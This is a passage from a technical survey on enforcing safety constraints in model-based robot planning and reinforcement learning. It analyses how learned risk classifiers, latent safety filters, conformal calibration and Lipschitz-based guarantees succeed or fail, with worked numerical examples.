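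If the risk network detects no danger in the policy's plan, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the planner looks for the acceptable plan closest to the original, and its choice depends on how closeness is measured. Suppose the original action moves the robot straight into a wall at speed v, and the alternative is to slide along the wall at speed w. The squared difference between the two actions is v² + w², which is smallest at w = 0, so the robot stops and stays there. Deng and colleagues add the squared change in speed, (w − v)². The total is then smallest at w = v/2, so the robot moves along the wall at half its original speed.

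This reduced the share of runs with a violation from 21.5% to 2.3% in a two-room navigation task, from 84.5% to 37.8% for a jointed arm, and from 50% to 8.6% in unfamiliar mazes. On the arm task, a planner with a separate recovery mode had a lower violation rate of 22%, but it reached the goal in 68% of runs, compared with 80% for the new method.

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, measured the effect of errors in the model. To train their constraint classifier, they placed simulated objects in allowed and forbidden positions and rendered an image of each scene. This provides as many examples of violations as the classifier needs without any accidents. They then tested one planner that uses the model's predictions as they are and another that keeps a margin around the predicted path, sized according to the model's past errors. The table gives the percentage of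 trials in which the robot obeyed the constraint, with about 35 trials per task.

| Constraint | No check | Check on the predicted path | Check with a margin for model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an arm's joint within a range of angles | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a gripper below 9 centimetres | 0% | 31% | 94% |
| Move a rope round an obstacle | 54% | 69% | 100% |

Checking the predicted path was enough to enforce the joint angle constraint, but not the gripper or rope constraints. The planner with the margin used the same world model and classifier, so most of the remaining violations in those two tasks came from treating uncertain predictions as exact. The margin reduced performance only slightly, since the robot still reached its goal in at least 88% of trials on every task.

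Other systems check a task policy's actions one at a time instead of searching for a whole plan. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a failure classifier on a world model's latent states and then learns reachability values from imagined runs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that designers can train such a classifier after the world model is finished or include the safety labels in the world model's training. Either way, the latent state must contain whatever the constraint depends on, which *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) identifies as a central assumption of the field.

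A planner can also work without an indicator. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) relies on the dynamics model not to predict motion into obstacles, and replans to correct errors. This may work for a solid wall, because walls also stop the robot in the training data. This approach does not protect against hazards that the robot can enter freely, such as the circles on the floor in Safety Gym.

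### When no plan passes the check

Sometimes every plan the planner considers violates the constraint, but the robot must still act. Younger's results suggest that such cases account for many of the remaining violations. Younger trained a world model on recorded Safety Gym runs and replaced the indicator with a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest violation. The planner starts with a sampled plan and improves it with a gradient-based optimiser. With safety margins of 0.1 to 0.5 metres, 21% of episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% for two sampling planners with the same computing time, a difference too small to be conclusive.

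At least 93% of each planner's violations followed a plan that had failed the check. Younger's planner had a violation within ten steps after 0.04% of the plans that passed and 3% of those that failed. The learned check was therefore a good warning, but the planner had no fallback and carried out its best plan even when that plan failed the check.

A stricter check can make this problem worse. On Point Goal 2, widening the margin from zero to 0.1 or 0.2 metres reduced the violation rate from 37% to 13%, but widening it to 0.5 metres raised the rate to 43%. At that margin, the optimiser failed to find an acceptable plan nearby on 26% of steps. Computing time also makes such planners hard to use on fast robots. Each decision took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, during which a robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel about a metre.

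Planners use different fallbacks when no plan meets the constraints. SPOWL returns to its trained policy, and Deng and colleagues' planner either stops the robot or takes the least risky plan. LS3 relaxes its safe-set condition, lowering the required probability by a fifth each time no plan qualifies. It enforces both its constraints through large negative rewards, so it can also choose an unsafe plan if it finds nothing better.

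A planner with several constraints also needs a rule for which one to give up first. In Roldan Sanchez and colleagues' navigation task, the robot should stay in a lane and keep out of a forbidden region, but the lane runs through the region. A planner that ranked both constraints above the task never reached the goal, and so satisfied both in all 20 trials. Another planner, which summed penalties with equal weights, always reached the goal but entered the forbidden region every time, even though avoiding the region was meant to take priority over staying in the lane.

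Roldan Sanchez and colleagues instead rank the requirements. The planner first discards plans that make too little progress, then those that enter the forbidden region, then those that leave the lane. If a step would eliminate every remaining plan, the planner keeps those closest to meeting that requirement. The robot reached the goal in all 20 trials and left the lane but never entered the region. With the last two requirements swapped, it entered the region but never left the lane. The planner had exact dynamics and exact constraints in these trials, so estimation error did not cause the conflict. The ranking had the same effect in a pushing task where a world model predicted the states and learned classifiers checked them.

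## How approximate constraint checks go wrong

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues' navigation trials used exact dynamics and exact constraints, so a plan that passed the check was safe. When a classifier checks states predicted by a dynamics model, a dangerous plan can pass. Accepting a dangerous plan is usually worse than rejecting a safe one, because a planner that rejects a safe plan has others to choose from.

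### High accuracy, no detection

Violations are rare in most training data. In Recovery RL's block-lifting data, 363 of 20,000 transitions contained a violation, so a classifier that labelled every transition safe would be 98.2% accurate but detect no violations. The problem grows as the robot becomes safer. In Liu and colleagues' safest runs, the robot averaged 7 violations in 10,000 steps, and the same classifier would be 99.93% accurate.

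Balanced accuracy helps reveal this problem because it averages the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that the classifier labels correctly. Labelling everything safe therefore scores only 50%. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* reports both measures for a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let it overheat. A classifier that used colour images had 87% accuracy but only 63% balanced accuracy. With thermal images, the figures were 97% and 98%.

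The usual remedy, as in Liu and colleagues' planner, is to train on a larger share of violations, but this changes what the classifier's output means. Suppose a designer trains on equal numbers of safe and unsafe transitions from the block-lifting data. An output of 0.2 then means that the odds of a violation are 1 to 4 in the balanced data. The original data has 54 safe transitions for every unsafe one, so the real odds are about 1 to 216. A planner that rejects everything above 0.2 therefore rejects transitions with a risk above about 0.5%, rather than 20%. The designer can correct for this by rescaling the output or by choosing the threshold on data with the original proportions.

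### Predictions that leave the training data

A planner feeds each predicted state back into the dynamics model to get the next one, so errors can compound. If the prediction is off by 1 centimetre after the first step and each further step multiplies the error by 1.5, the error is 2.3 centimetres after three steps and 38 centimetres after ten.

The classifier may also receive latent states unlike any in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a worse case with a simulated car. In that example, the training data never showed the car entering a certain forbidden region. When the world model simulated the car driving into it, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. A classifier can correctly label that image safe even though the real car would be in the forbidden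 region.

Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't help much here, because the invented state looks normal. In a related test, Seo and colleagues compared several ways of detecting unfamiliar situations. A filter recognised 56% of unsafe states with a method that used only the predicted state, and 95% with their own method, which also uses the state and action that led to the prediction.

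A designer can look for drift by running recorded actions through the model and comparing the predicted safety labels with the recorded ones. If the labels agree at first and diverge later, the plan is longer than the model can predict accurately. Shortening the plan reduces the error, but the planner can no longer detect dangers beyond the new horizon.

### A search that finds the check's mistakes

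A classifier's average error rate can be a poor guide to the safety of the chosen plan, because the planner picks the highest-reward plan that the classifier accepts. Suppose the planner samples 1,000 plans, of which 900 go round a hazard and 100 take a shortcut through it. The classifier wrongly accepts each shortcut with probability 2%, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Since shortcuts earn more reward, the planner then chooses an unsafe plan.

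Liu and colleagues' algorithm returns the highest-reward plan from its final set of elites, so a single unsafe plan misjudged as safe can be enough to cause a violation. Averaging the elites would reduce the effect of one bad plan, but several could still move the average into the hazard.

Wilcox and colleagues saw a similar effect with LS3's safe set. Raising the score a state needed to belong to the set at first kept the robot closer to its past successes. When they raised it too far, performance fell because the planner exploited local peaks in the classifier's estimate. Few good states meet such a strict requirement, so states scored too high by mistake probably make up a larger share of those that qualify.

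The warning sign is that chosen plans violate constraints more often than their predicted risks imply. Retraining on the true outcomes of those plans corrects the errors they have exposed so far. Using the worst prediction from an ensemble also helps, provided the networks make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues train each network in their ensemble on 80% of the same dataset, so none of the networks learns from situations missing from that dataset.

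A check can stay reliable even when it is used to select plans. The plans that passed Younger's check rarely led to a violation. The planner kept a margin around hazards, which left room for small errors.

### Twenty simulations and a tolerance of 0.2

Even with a perfect model, a planner can accept a dangerous plan if it runs too few simulations. LS3 simulates each plan 20 times with a tolerance of 0.2. If the tolerance is a limit on the share of unsafe simulations, a plan passes with up to four unsafe simulations. Suppose the plan has only one dangerous step, and each simulation violates the constraint there with the true probability. The number of unsafe simulations then follows a binomial distribution, which gives the following chances of passing.

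| True risk | At most 4 of 20 unsafe | At most 1 of 20 unsafe | At most 20 of 100 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 39% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 7% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.002% | almost 0 |

A plan with a true risk of 0.3, well over the limit, passes 24% of the time. Among 1,000 plans with a true risk of 0.5, about six will pass by chance.

Allowing only one unsafe simulation removes nearly all of these errors, but it also rejects 61% of plans whose risk is 0.1, which is acceptable. Running 100 simulations separates good plans from bad ones much better, but for LS3's pushing task it would raise the number of predicted states per action from 300,000 to 1.5 million.

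The cross-entropy method partly protects against plans that pass by luck, because each round draws and simulates new plans. If a risky plan passes in one round, the next round draws similar plans, and most of those will fail. But repetition doesn't correct a flaw in the model or the classifier, which can affect every simulation.

Applying the tolerance to each step separately allows still more risk. If each of five steps has a violation probability of 0.2 and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the steps are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 20%, when the same simulations are unsafe at every step, to 100%, when no simulation has more than one violation.

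LS3's experiments may be closer to the lower figure. Wilcox and colleagues freeze the state after a violation until the episode ends. If the dynamics model has learned this, a simulation that becomes unsafe at one step stays unsafe, so the limit at the last checked step covers all the earlier ones. That limit doesn't cover the earlier steps if a robot can drive through a hazard and out again, so the planner should then count a whole simulation as unsafe if any of its states is, as SAVED does.

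### One tolerance, two meanings

These calculations depend on what the tolerance means, which Wilcox and colleagues describe in two ways. In the main text, it is a limit on the probability that a predicted state violates the constraint. In the appendix and on the project page, *Latent Space Safe Sets (LS3)*, it is a cut-off that determines whether a predicted state counts as a violation.

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.3 in all 20 simulations. If 0.2 is the classifier's cut-off, every simulation counts as a violation and the planner rejects the plan. If the cut-off is 0.5 and 0.2 is the maximum share of violations, no simulation counts as a violation and the plan passes. In the first case, the planner also needs a rule for how many violations to accept. If it accepts none and the classifier is always right, a plan with a true risk of 0.3 passes only 0.08% of the time.

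LS3's safe-set threshold, δ, has the same ambiguity, but the cut-off reading makes more sense here. δ usually starts at 0.8, and when no plan qualifies, the planner multiplies it by 0.8 to make the condition easier to meet. The formula in the main text requires the last state to be in the safe set with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so lowering δ from 0.8 to 0.64 would instead raise the required probability from 0.2 to 0.36. If δ is a cut-off on the classifier's output, lowering it does make the condition easier to meet. This doesn't settle the meaning of the constraint tolerance, so anyone who reimplements LS3 should state which interpretation they used.

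### Fallbacks that accept a worse plan

After each reduction, LS3 restarts its search from the first round. The cut-off falls from 0.8 to 0.26 after five reductions and to 0.09 after ten. By then the planner accepts a final state that is very unlikely to be safe according to the classifier, although the condition nominally still applies. A designer could record the number of reductions as a warning sign and stop the robot when the cut-off reaches a fixed minimum.

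Robust cross-entropy planning falls back on the plans with the lowest predicted cost, 12 out of 500. Its cost discount of 0.4 per step can favour delay too strongly. Suppose one plan clips the corner of a hazard at the first step and leaves at once, for a cost of 1. Another enters at the second step and stays inside for the other seven steps of the plan. Its cost is

0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁷ = 0.67,

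so the planner prefers seven violations to one. If the planner doesn't find a way out at the next step, the robot ends up in the hazard for longer. A discount closer to 1 would give more weight to the length of the violation.

Both fallbacks rely on the same model and classifier that rejected the original plans. Recovery RL instead uses a separate recovery policy.

### Filters that treat the unfamiliar as unsafe

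A latent safety filter has a fallback policy of this kind, which takes over when the task policy's next action would lead to a latent state with too low a reachability value. (Higher values mean safer here.)

The value function usually learns from a constraint classifier. According to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), the classifier's output tends to stay near its extremes and jump between them, so it is a poor measure of distance to danger. The resulting value estimates can also be inaccurate for the task policy's actions, which the filter has to evaluate.

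Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, adds a measure of how unfamiliar each transition is. An ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, each giving a bell-shaped distribution. The score is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is an entropy, a measure of spread. If all the networks predict the same distribution, however wide, the two terms are equal and u is 0. If each predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, u is high. UNISafe counts any transition above a threshold as a failure when it trains the value function and the fallback policy. The fallback policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations before the robot reaches them.

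Seo and colleagues set the threshold using recordings kept out of training, so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. In a test with the simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

Another test of the filter used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions. "Total variance" is a version of UNISafe that does not separate randomness from lack of data.

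| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Filter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter, and completed slightly more tasks. The total-variance version had even fewer failures but often prevented the arm from finishing. A filter trained only on successful runs failed in 28% of trials, so detecting unfamiliar situations was a poor substitute for training on real violations. Seo and colleagues also tried UNISafe on a physical robot playing Jenga, using 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in a collapse. When they replayed 50 failed runs, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter.

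### When the ensemble agrees on the wrong answer

An ensemble can detect a lack of data only if its members disagree. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built a case in which the members agree despite a lack of data. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. The car's positions and headings in the zone resembled those in the training data, so the networks all made the same wrong prediction. As a result, UNISafe's score barely changed when the car entered the zone, and the car hit an obstacle.

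Another filter, ACoFi, compares its value estimate with an updated estimate one step later. This check failed too, because both estimates came from the same faulty model and agreed with each other.

After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value. With the safety threshold of 0.15 used in one of their simulations, the fallback policy would take over if a state within the radius had a value of 0.05, even if the predicted state had a value of 0.4.

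The radius adapts to the errors. Their filter aims for 20% of errors to exceed it, and adjusts a parameter α by

α ← α + 0.05 × (0.2 − m),

where m is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it did not. One such error lowers α by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each smaller error raises α by 0.01. The filter also caps the radius, since a very large one would include latent states that make no physical sense.

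An experiment compared four filters in 480 runs on a physical arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using replays of successful and failed throws. All four rescued many failed throws under normal conditions. When the camera images arrived ten steps late (about two-thirds of a second), the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others. UNISafe did well when the tomato was suddenly jerked out of the pan, an action its ensemble flagged as unfamiliar.

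The two methods also fail differently. In a simulated task with delayed images and altered timing, UNISafe had the fewest failures but kept stalling because it classified so many states as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter completed more tasks but had somewhat more failures. Because the filter relies on past prediction errors, it may react too late if the first bad prediction comes just before a collision. Starting with the widest permitted radius reduces this risk early in a run, but the filter has no formal safety guarantee.

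### When the encoder drops the hazard

A latent state can be predicted accurately and still omit information needed to check the constraint. As with identical sensor readings, a filter cannot distinguish two scenes that share a latent state. If an action is safe in one scene and dangerous in the other, the filter will either accept it in both or refuse it in both.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proposes measuring this problem from recorded transitions. The method groups similar latent states and actions into cells, then calculates the *overlap*, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If 60 of 100 safe transitions share cells with dangerous ones, the overlap is 60%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse those 60 to catch every danger in the data.

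In a navigation task where a ball had to get past a block, the overlap was 96% to 97% for the latent state that the planner used. A separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, reduced it to 44% to 46%. At the same permitted rate of missed dangers, the filter with the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions of the three designs compared and let the planner reach the most goals. These filters did not have to make one decision per cell, so their refusal rates could fall below the overlap.

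### Hazards the sensors do not show

A better encoder cannot recover information that the camera never recorded. The wax experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* tested this with a temperature limit of 72°C, which is hard to judge from a colour image. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it before the wax exceeded the limit. It did so in all 20 trials when given both colour and thermal images, but failed in 85% of trials when given only colour images.

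The colour-only filter often intervened before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy then left the pan where it was. In tests on recorded runs, the colour-only world model wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with thermal images. In one example, the colour-only model predicted that lifting the pan would cause a violation. A fallback policy trained on such predictions is unlikely to learn to lift the pan.

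Training on thermal images helped even when the robot did not use a thermal camera. The researchers trained another world model to reconstruct both colour and thermal images from colour input alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. The extra training probably taught the model that lifting the pan cools the wax, but the colour images still did not show the wax's temperature.

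In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. Across 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model estimated a risk below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

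The researchers then used those 50 spills to choose a threshold for each model, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. The threshold was 0.24 with the touch sensor and 0.02 without it. In new trials, both versions let through 14% of pours from a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the robot completed 60% of harmless pours with the touch sensor, but only 18% with the camera alone.

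## What can be guaranteed when the check is approximate

A check on a predicted state can be wrong because the classifier mislabels the state or because the robot ends up in a different one. A designer who can bound both errors can also bound how many more violations a plan may cause than the check predicts.

### From one-step errors to a whole plan

For a plan of H actions, let e be the average difference between the classifier's output and the true indicator over the states the model predicts, and let m bound the model's error at each step. *Total variation distance* measures this model error as the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. If m is 0.01 and the model gives a 3% chance of entering a hazard at the next step, the true chance is between 2% and 4%.

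Now imagine running the plan in the model and in reality side by side, with the random outcomes matched as closely as possible. At each step the two runs separate with probability at most m, so the chance that they have separated by step t is at most tm. The predicted and true violation probabilities at step t therefore differ by at most e + tm. Adding up the steps gives

gap in expected violations ≤ He + m(1 + 2 + … + H) = He + mH(H + 1)/2.

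With e = m = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 for a five-step plan. For a 100-step plan, the bound is 1 + 50.5 = 51.5, which is too loose to be useful because a plan with no predicted violations could still spend about half its time in a hazard.

The rapid growth can occur in the actual number of violations, not only in the bound. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance at each step of sliding into a pit it cannot leave, and the model never predicts a slide. The true expected number of violating steps is 0.148 over five steps, close to the 0.15 that the formula allows for model error. Over 100 steps it is 37, because an early slide causes a violation at every later step.

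The violation probability is easier to bound because a run counts only once, however long the robot stays in the pit. If the classifier outputs 0 or 1, the predicted and true probabilities differ by at most H(e + m). This bound is 0.10 for five steps but reaches 1 at 50 steps.

Replanning also helps, because each prediction then starts from the real state, so the estimate of the next step's risk is off by at most e + m. Over 100 steps, these errors add up to at most 2 expected violations, compared with 51.5 for a plan carried out without replanning. But this limits only the error in the predicted risks. If the robot reaches a state where every action is dangerous, the planner can predict the violation correctly but not prevent it.

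### Where the errors have to be small

The bound requires e to be small on the states of the plan the planner chooses. A low error on a test set does not ensure this, because the planner tends to select plans that the classifier gets wrong. If the average error over 1,000 candidate plans is 0.01, ten of them could have an error of 1. For each of those ten, the five-step bound is 5.15, which is more than the number of steps.

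With latent states, e may be undefined. Wilcox and colleagues note that the states their model predicts may not correspond to any valid image. A latent state that matches no real situation neither satisfies nor violates the constraint, so there is no correct label to compare with the classifier's output.

A designer can avoid this problem by measuring e on the real states that the plan reaches, where the indicator is defined. The same bound then follows, with the model's error applied to the classifier's output instead of the true indicator. But m can still make the bound useless, because the total variation distance is 1 if the predicted latent states never coincide with encodings of real images.

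### Why an indicator breaks proofs that assume smoothness

Total variation distance can also be large when the model is nearly right. If a robot moves deterministically and the model places it a millimetre from its true position, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so m is 1. Many proofs therefore measure errors as distances and assume that the safety function g is Lipschitz continuous, so that for some constant L,

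|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes Lipschitz continuity with a known constant L, and that the agent starts in states known to be safe. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) makes similar assumptions about how safety depends on the policy's parameters, and describes Lipschitz continuity as a relatively common assumption in safe learning.

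The assumption lets an agent learn about places it has not visited. Suppose g is the distance to the nearest hazard, so L is 1. A robot that measures 0.5 metres at one spot knows that every point less than 0.5 metres away is safe. It can move to one of those points, measure again and extend the known safe area.

An indicator doesn't show how close a safe state is to the boundary. When states are continuous, it also has no finite Lipschitz constant L, because two states on either side of the boundary have values of 0 and 1 however close together they are. If they are a millimetre apart, L must be at least 1,000 per metre, and if they are a micrometre apart, it must be at least a million. On a grid of states 10 centimetres apart, an indicator does have a constant, 10 per metre, but a safe state's neighbour could still be forbidden under that constant, so the agent can never certify a new state.

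### Testing the repairs

The simplest fix is to enlarge the forbidden set by a distance ρ. If the model's position error never exceeds ρ, a predicted state outside the enlarged set guarantees that the true state is outside the original one. The indicator still jumps, but at the boundary of the enlarged set, where an error of up to ρ cannot make a forbidden state pass the check.

The margin needed depends on how far ahead the robot plans. For the round robot and the post, a model error of 2.3 centimetres after three steps requires a margin that enlarges the forbidden area by 12%. If the error grows to 38 centimetres after ten steps, the forbidden area must be nearly four times its original size. The guarantee also requires the error to stay within ρ in every prediction. If the error exceeds ρ in 1% of predictions, the guarantee fails in up to 1% of them.

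A designer who wants to limit average cost can use a sloping safety margin instead. Let D(s) be the distance to the forbidden set, and replace the indicator with

c(s) = max(0, 1 − D(s)/ρ).

A ramp cost is 1 in the forbidden set and falls linearly to 0 at a distance ρ from it. It is never lower than the indicator of the forbidden set, so a limit on its expected sum also limits the expected number of violations. With ρ = 0.1 metres, its Lipschitz constant is 10, and a position error of 1 centimetre changes the cost by at most 0.1. However, a robot incurs a cost of 0.5 at each step it spends 5 centimetres from the forbidden set, even if it never enters.

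The third repair replaces the indicator with a signed distance. For example, *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) defines the safe set as the states where a Lipschitz function h is at least 0, and limits the probability that a run leaves that set. The paper also assumes known dynamics.

All three repairs need a meaningful distance to the forbidden set, which some rules lack. Distances between latent states are a poor substitute because a small change in the latent vector doesn't necessarily mean a small change in the scene.

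Making the learned estimate smooth does not solve the problem either. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) divides each weight matrix in its safety critic by an estimate of the most it can stretch a vector, which keeps the critic's Lipschitz constant at or below 2.5. This makes it easier to search for a safer action. But such a function needs a distance of at least 0.4 to rise from 0 to 1, so it cannot reproduce an indicator's jump. The paper accordingly uses the term "empirical safe set" and does not claim that the robot will always stay inside it.

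Random motion can do the smoothing instead. If the robot's position after each step has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, aiming 1 centimetre closer to a hazard changes the chance of landing in it by at most 8 percentage points, however sharp the hazard's edge. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in a proof that covers any bounded cost, including an indicator.

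### Limits on average cost

Bai and colleagues' method of training under a tighter limit works only if the limit is tightened by more than the possible error. For a five-step plan with e = m, the gap is at most 20e. If the real limit is 0.05 expected violations, both errors must be below 0.0025 for the tightened limit to stay above zero.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, tighten the limit at every update. They constrain the expected value of the highest cost in a run, which for an indicator is exactly the violation probability. To the estimated cost of the new policy they add

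2(H + 1) × ε × √(δ/2),

where δ limits the size of the update and ε is the largest average change in cost, in any state, from switching to the new policy's actions. With 1,000 steps, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, the extra term is 2, which is more than any probability. Bringing it down to 0.05 would require a δ of about 0.00001, so learning would be extremely slow. The algorithm they tested only approximates this update.

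*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) gives each state an allowance for future cost. A policy may take an action if the present cost plus the average allowance of the next states is no more than the current state's allowance. Any policy that follows this rule in every state meets the overall limit.

The allowances can differ between states, which solves the problem of the yard whose gate is open half the time. With allowances of 0.05 at the start, 0.1 at the open gate and 0 at the shut one, the agent can take the short route whenever the gate is open. Chow and colleagues compute allowances from a baseline policy that already meets the limit, and prove that the permitted policies include an optimal one if the baseline is close enough to it. The guarantee is harder to keep when neural networks estimate the allowances. *A Review On Safe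 Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists as an open problem whether such certificates remain valid under approximation and on unfamiliar data.

For problems with few states, several algorithms keep the expected cost within the limit in every training episode, with high probability. They begin with a policy known to be strictly safe. Once they have enough data, they solve a linear program that uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost, so the agent explores only with policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit.

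*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends this to linear CMDPs, in which the transition probabilities and costs are weighted sums of known features, so the number of states can be very large. But an indicator can serve as a cost only if the features can express its jump, for instance because the indicator is itself a feature. Features from an image encoder trained on other data are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

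The bound on how often the agent must fall back on its known safe policy is proportional to H⁴/ξ², where H is the horizon and ξ is the gap between that policy's cost and the limit. Doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 16, and halving the gap multiplies it by 4. If the limit is zero violations, there is no gap, so the theorem does not apply. As in Bai and colleagues' work, "zero violation" here refers to expected cost, not individual runs.

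### Calibrated uncertainty about the dynamics

Vignola and colleagues model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction an error band that narrows as data accumulate. They assume that the true dynamics differ from a rough initial model by at most a known amount, and that some policy is safe under all dynamics within that bound. Their algorithm draws many complete candidate models of the dynamics and requires the policy to meet a tightened limit in all of them.

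The proof requires only one candidate to be close to the truth. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being close enough, three million candidates give a 95% chance that at least one is. The number of candidates required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

If the close candidate's error is at most ζ in each of n state variables, the limit has to be tightened by

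ζ × √n × T² × c_max / σ,

where T is the number of steps, c_max is the highest cost of a step and σ is the size of the noise. The T² has the same origin as the H² in the earlier bound. Suppose a robot's state is its two position coordinates, the noise is 5 centimetres, and the limit is 25 violations in 1,000 steps. The tightening stays below 25 only if the candidate predicts the robot's motion to within 0.9 micrometres, about a hundredth of the width of a hair.

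The theorem also assumes the cost function is known. A designer who replaces it with a classifier whose average error is 0.01 has to lower the limit by another 10 violations over 1,000 steps.

The algorithm stayed within the limit throughout training on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that constrained only the average prediction exceeded the limit on both. The method also worked on a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a pile of tyres, but that experiment used an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

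Even an accurate check leaves the question of what happens when no action passes it. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) includes this case in its bound on the long-run share of steps with a violation:

δ + q(1 − δ),

where δ is the risk of an action that passes and q is the share of steps at which none does. If δ is 0.01 and q is 0.05, the bound is 0.06. Most of it comes from the steps without an acceptable action, so improving the check alone would barely lower it.

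### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration makes no assumption about the model's accuracy. It uses past cases to choose a threshold, as *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* did with 50 spills for its rice-pouring robot. To let through at most 12% of spills, the standard method sets the threshold at the sixth lowest of the 50 predicted risks. A new spill's predicted risk is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among the old ones. Six of those positions are below the threshold, so the filter lets through at most 6/51, or 11.8%, of spills.

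This argument needs the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Cases from a fixed policy in an unchanged kitchen may be exchangeable, but those from a planner that searches 1,000 plans for one that passes are not, because the planner selects plans with unusually low predicted risks. Retraining the policy also changes the cases, so the designer would have to calibrate again. A stricter target needs more accidents to calibrate on, and a target of 1% needs 99 spills.

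The 11.8% is the share of dangerous plans that pass the filter. The violation probability also depends on how many of the proposed plans are dangerous. If one plan in 20 would cause a spill, the filter passes a spill-causing plan in about 0.6% of all cases. If every plan would cause one, it does so in 11.8% of cases.

Adaptive versions adjust the threshold as errors occur. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) proves a bound for the ACoFi filter, counting an error at each step where the task policy's action takes the learned safety value below a chosen margin. The share of steps with errors is at most a target α, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. If the learned value misses a danger, as in Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone test, a crash need not count as an error. The bound also allows errors to cluster, so with α = 0.1 a car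 could make 100 in a row during a long drive.

*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the same idea during training, with a guarantee that holds with high probability throughout learning.

### Guarantees for every run

The strongest guarantees require the most prior knowledge. Zhao, Chen and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee hard safety at every step of training without some knowledge of the dynamics, because without it there is no way to tell whether the agent's first action is safe.

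*Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Suttle, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the set of safe actions in each state is known. Its policy proposes actions at random until one is in the set, so it never takes an unsafe action, even before it has learned anything. The paper also assumes that the set is never empty. A robot moving too fast to stop before a wall has no safe action left, so the designer has to exclude that state from the set of safe states in advance. The paper leaves learning the set of safe actions to future work.

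*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) builds a safe set from recorded transitions, given a known Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. If the constant is 1.5 and a robot is within 2 centimetres of a recorded state, the same action will take it to within 3 centimetres of the recorded next state. Recording enough states to cover the space is difficult in high dimensions. A grid with a state every 2 centimetres needs 2,500 points for a square metre, but a similar grid in six dimensions needs about 16 billion.

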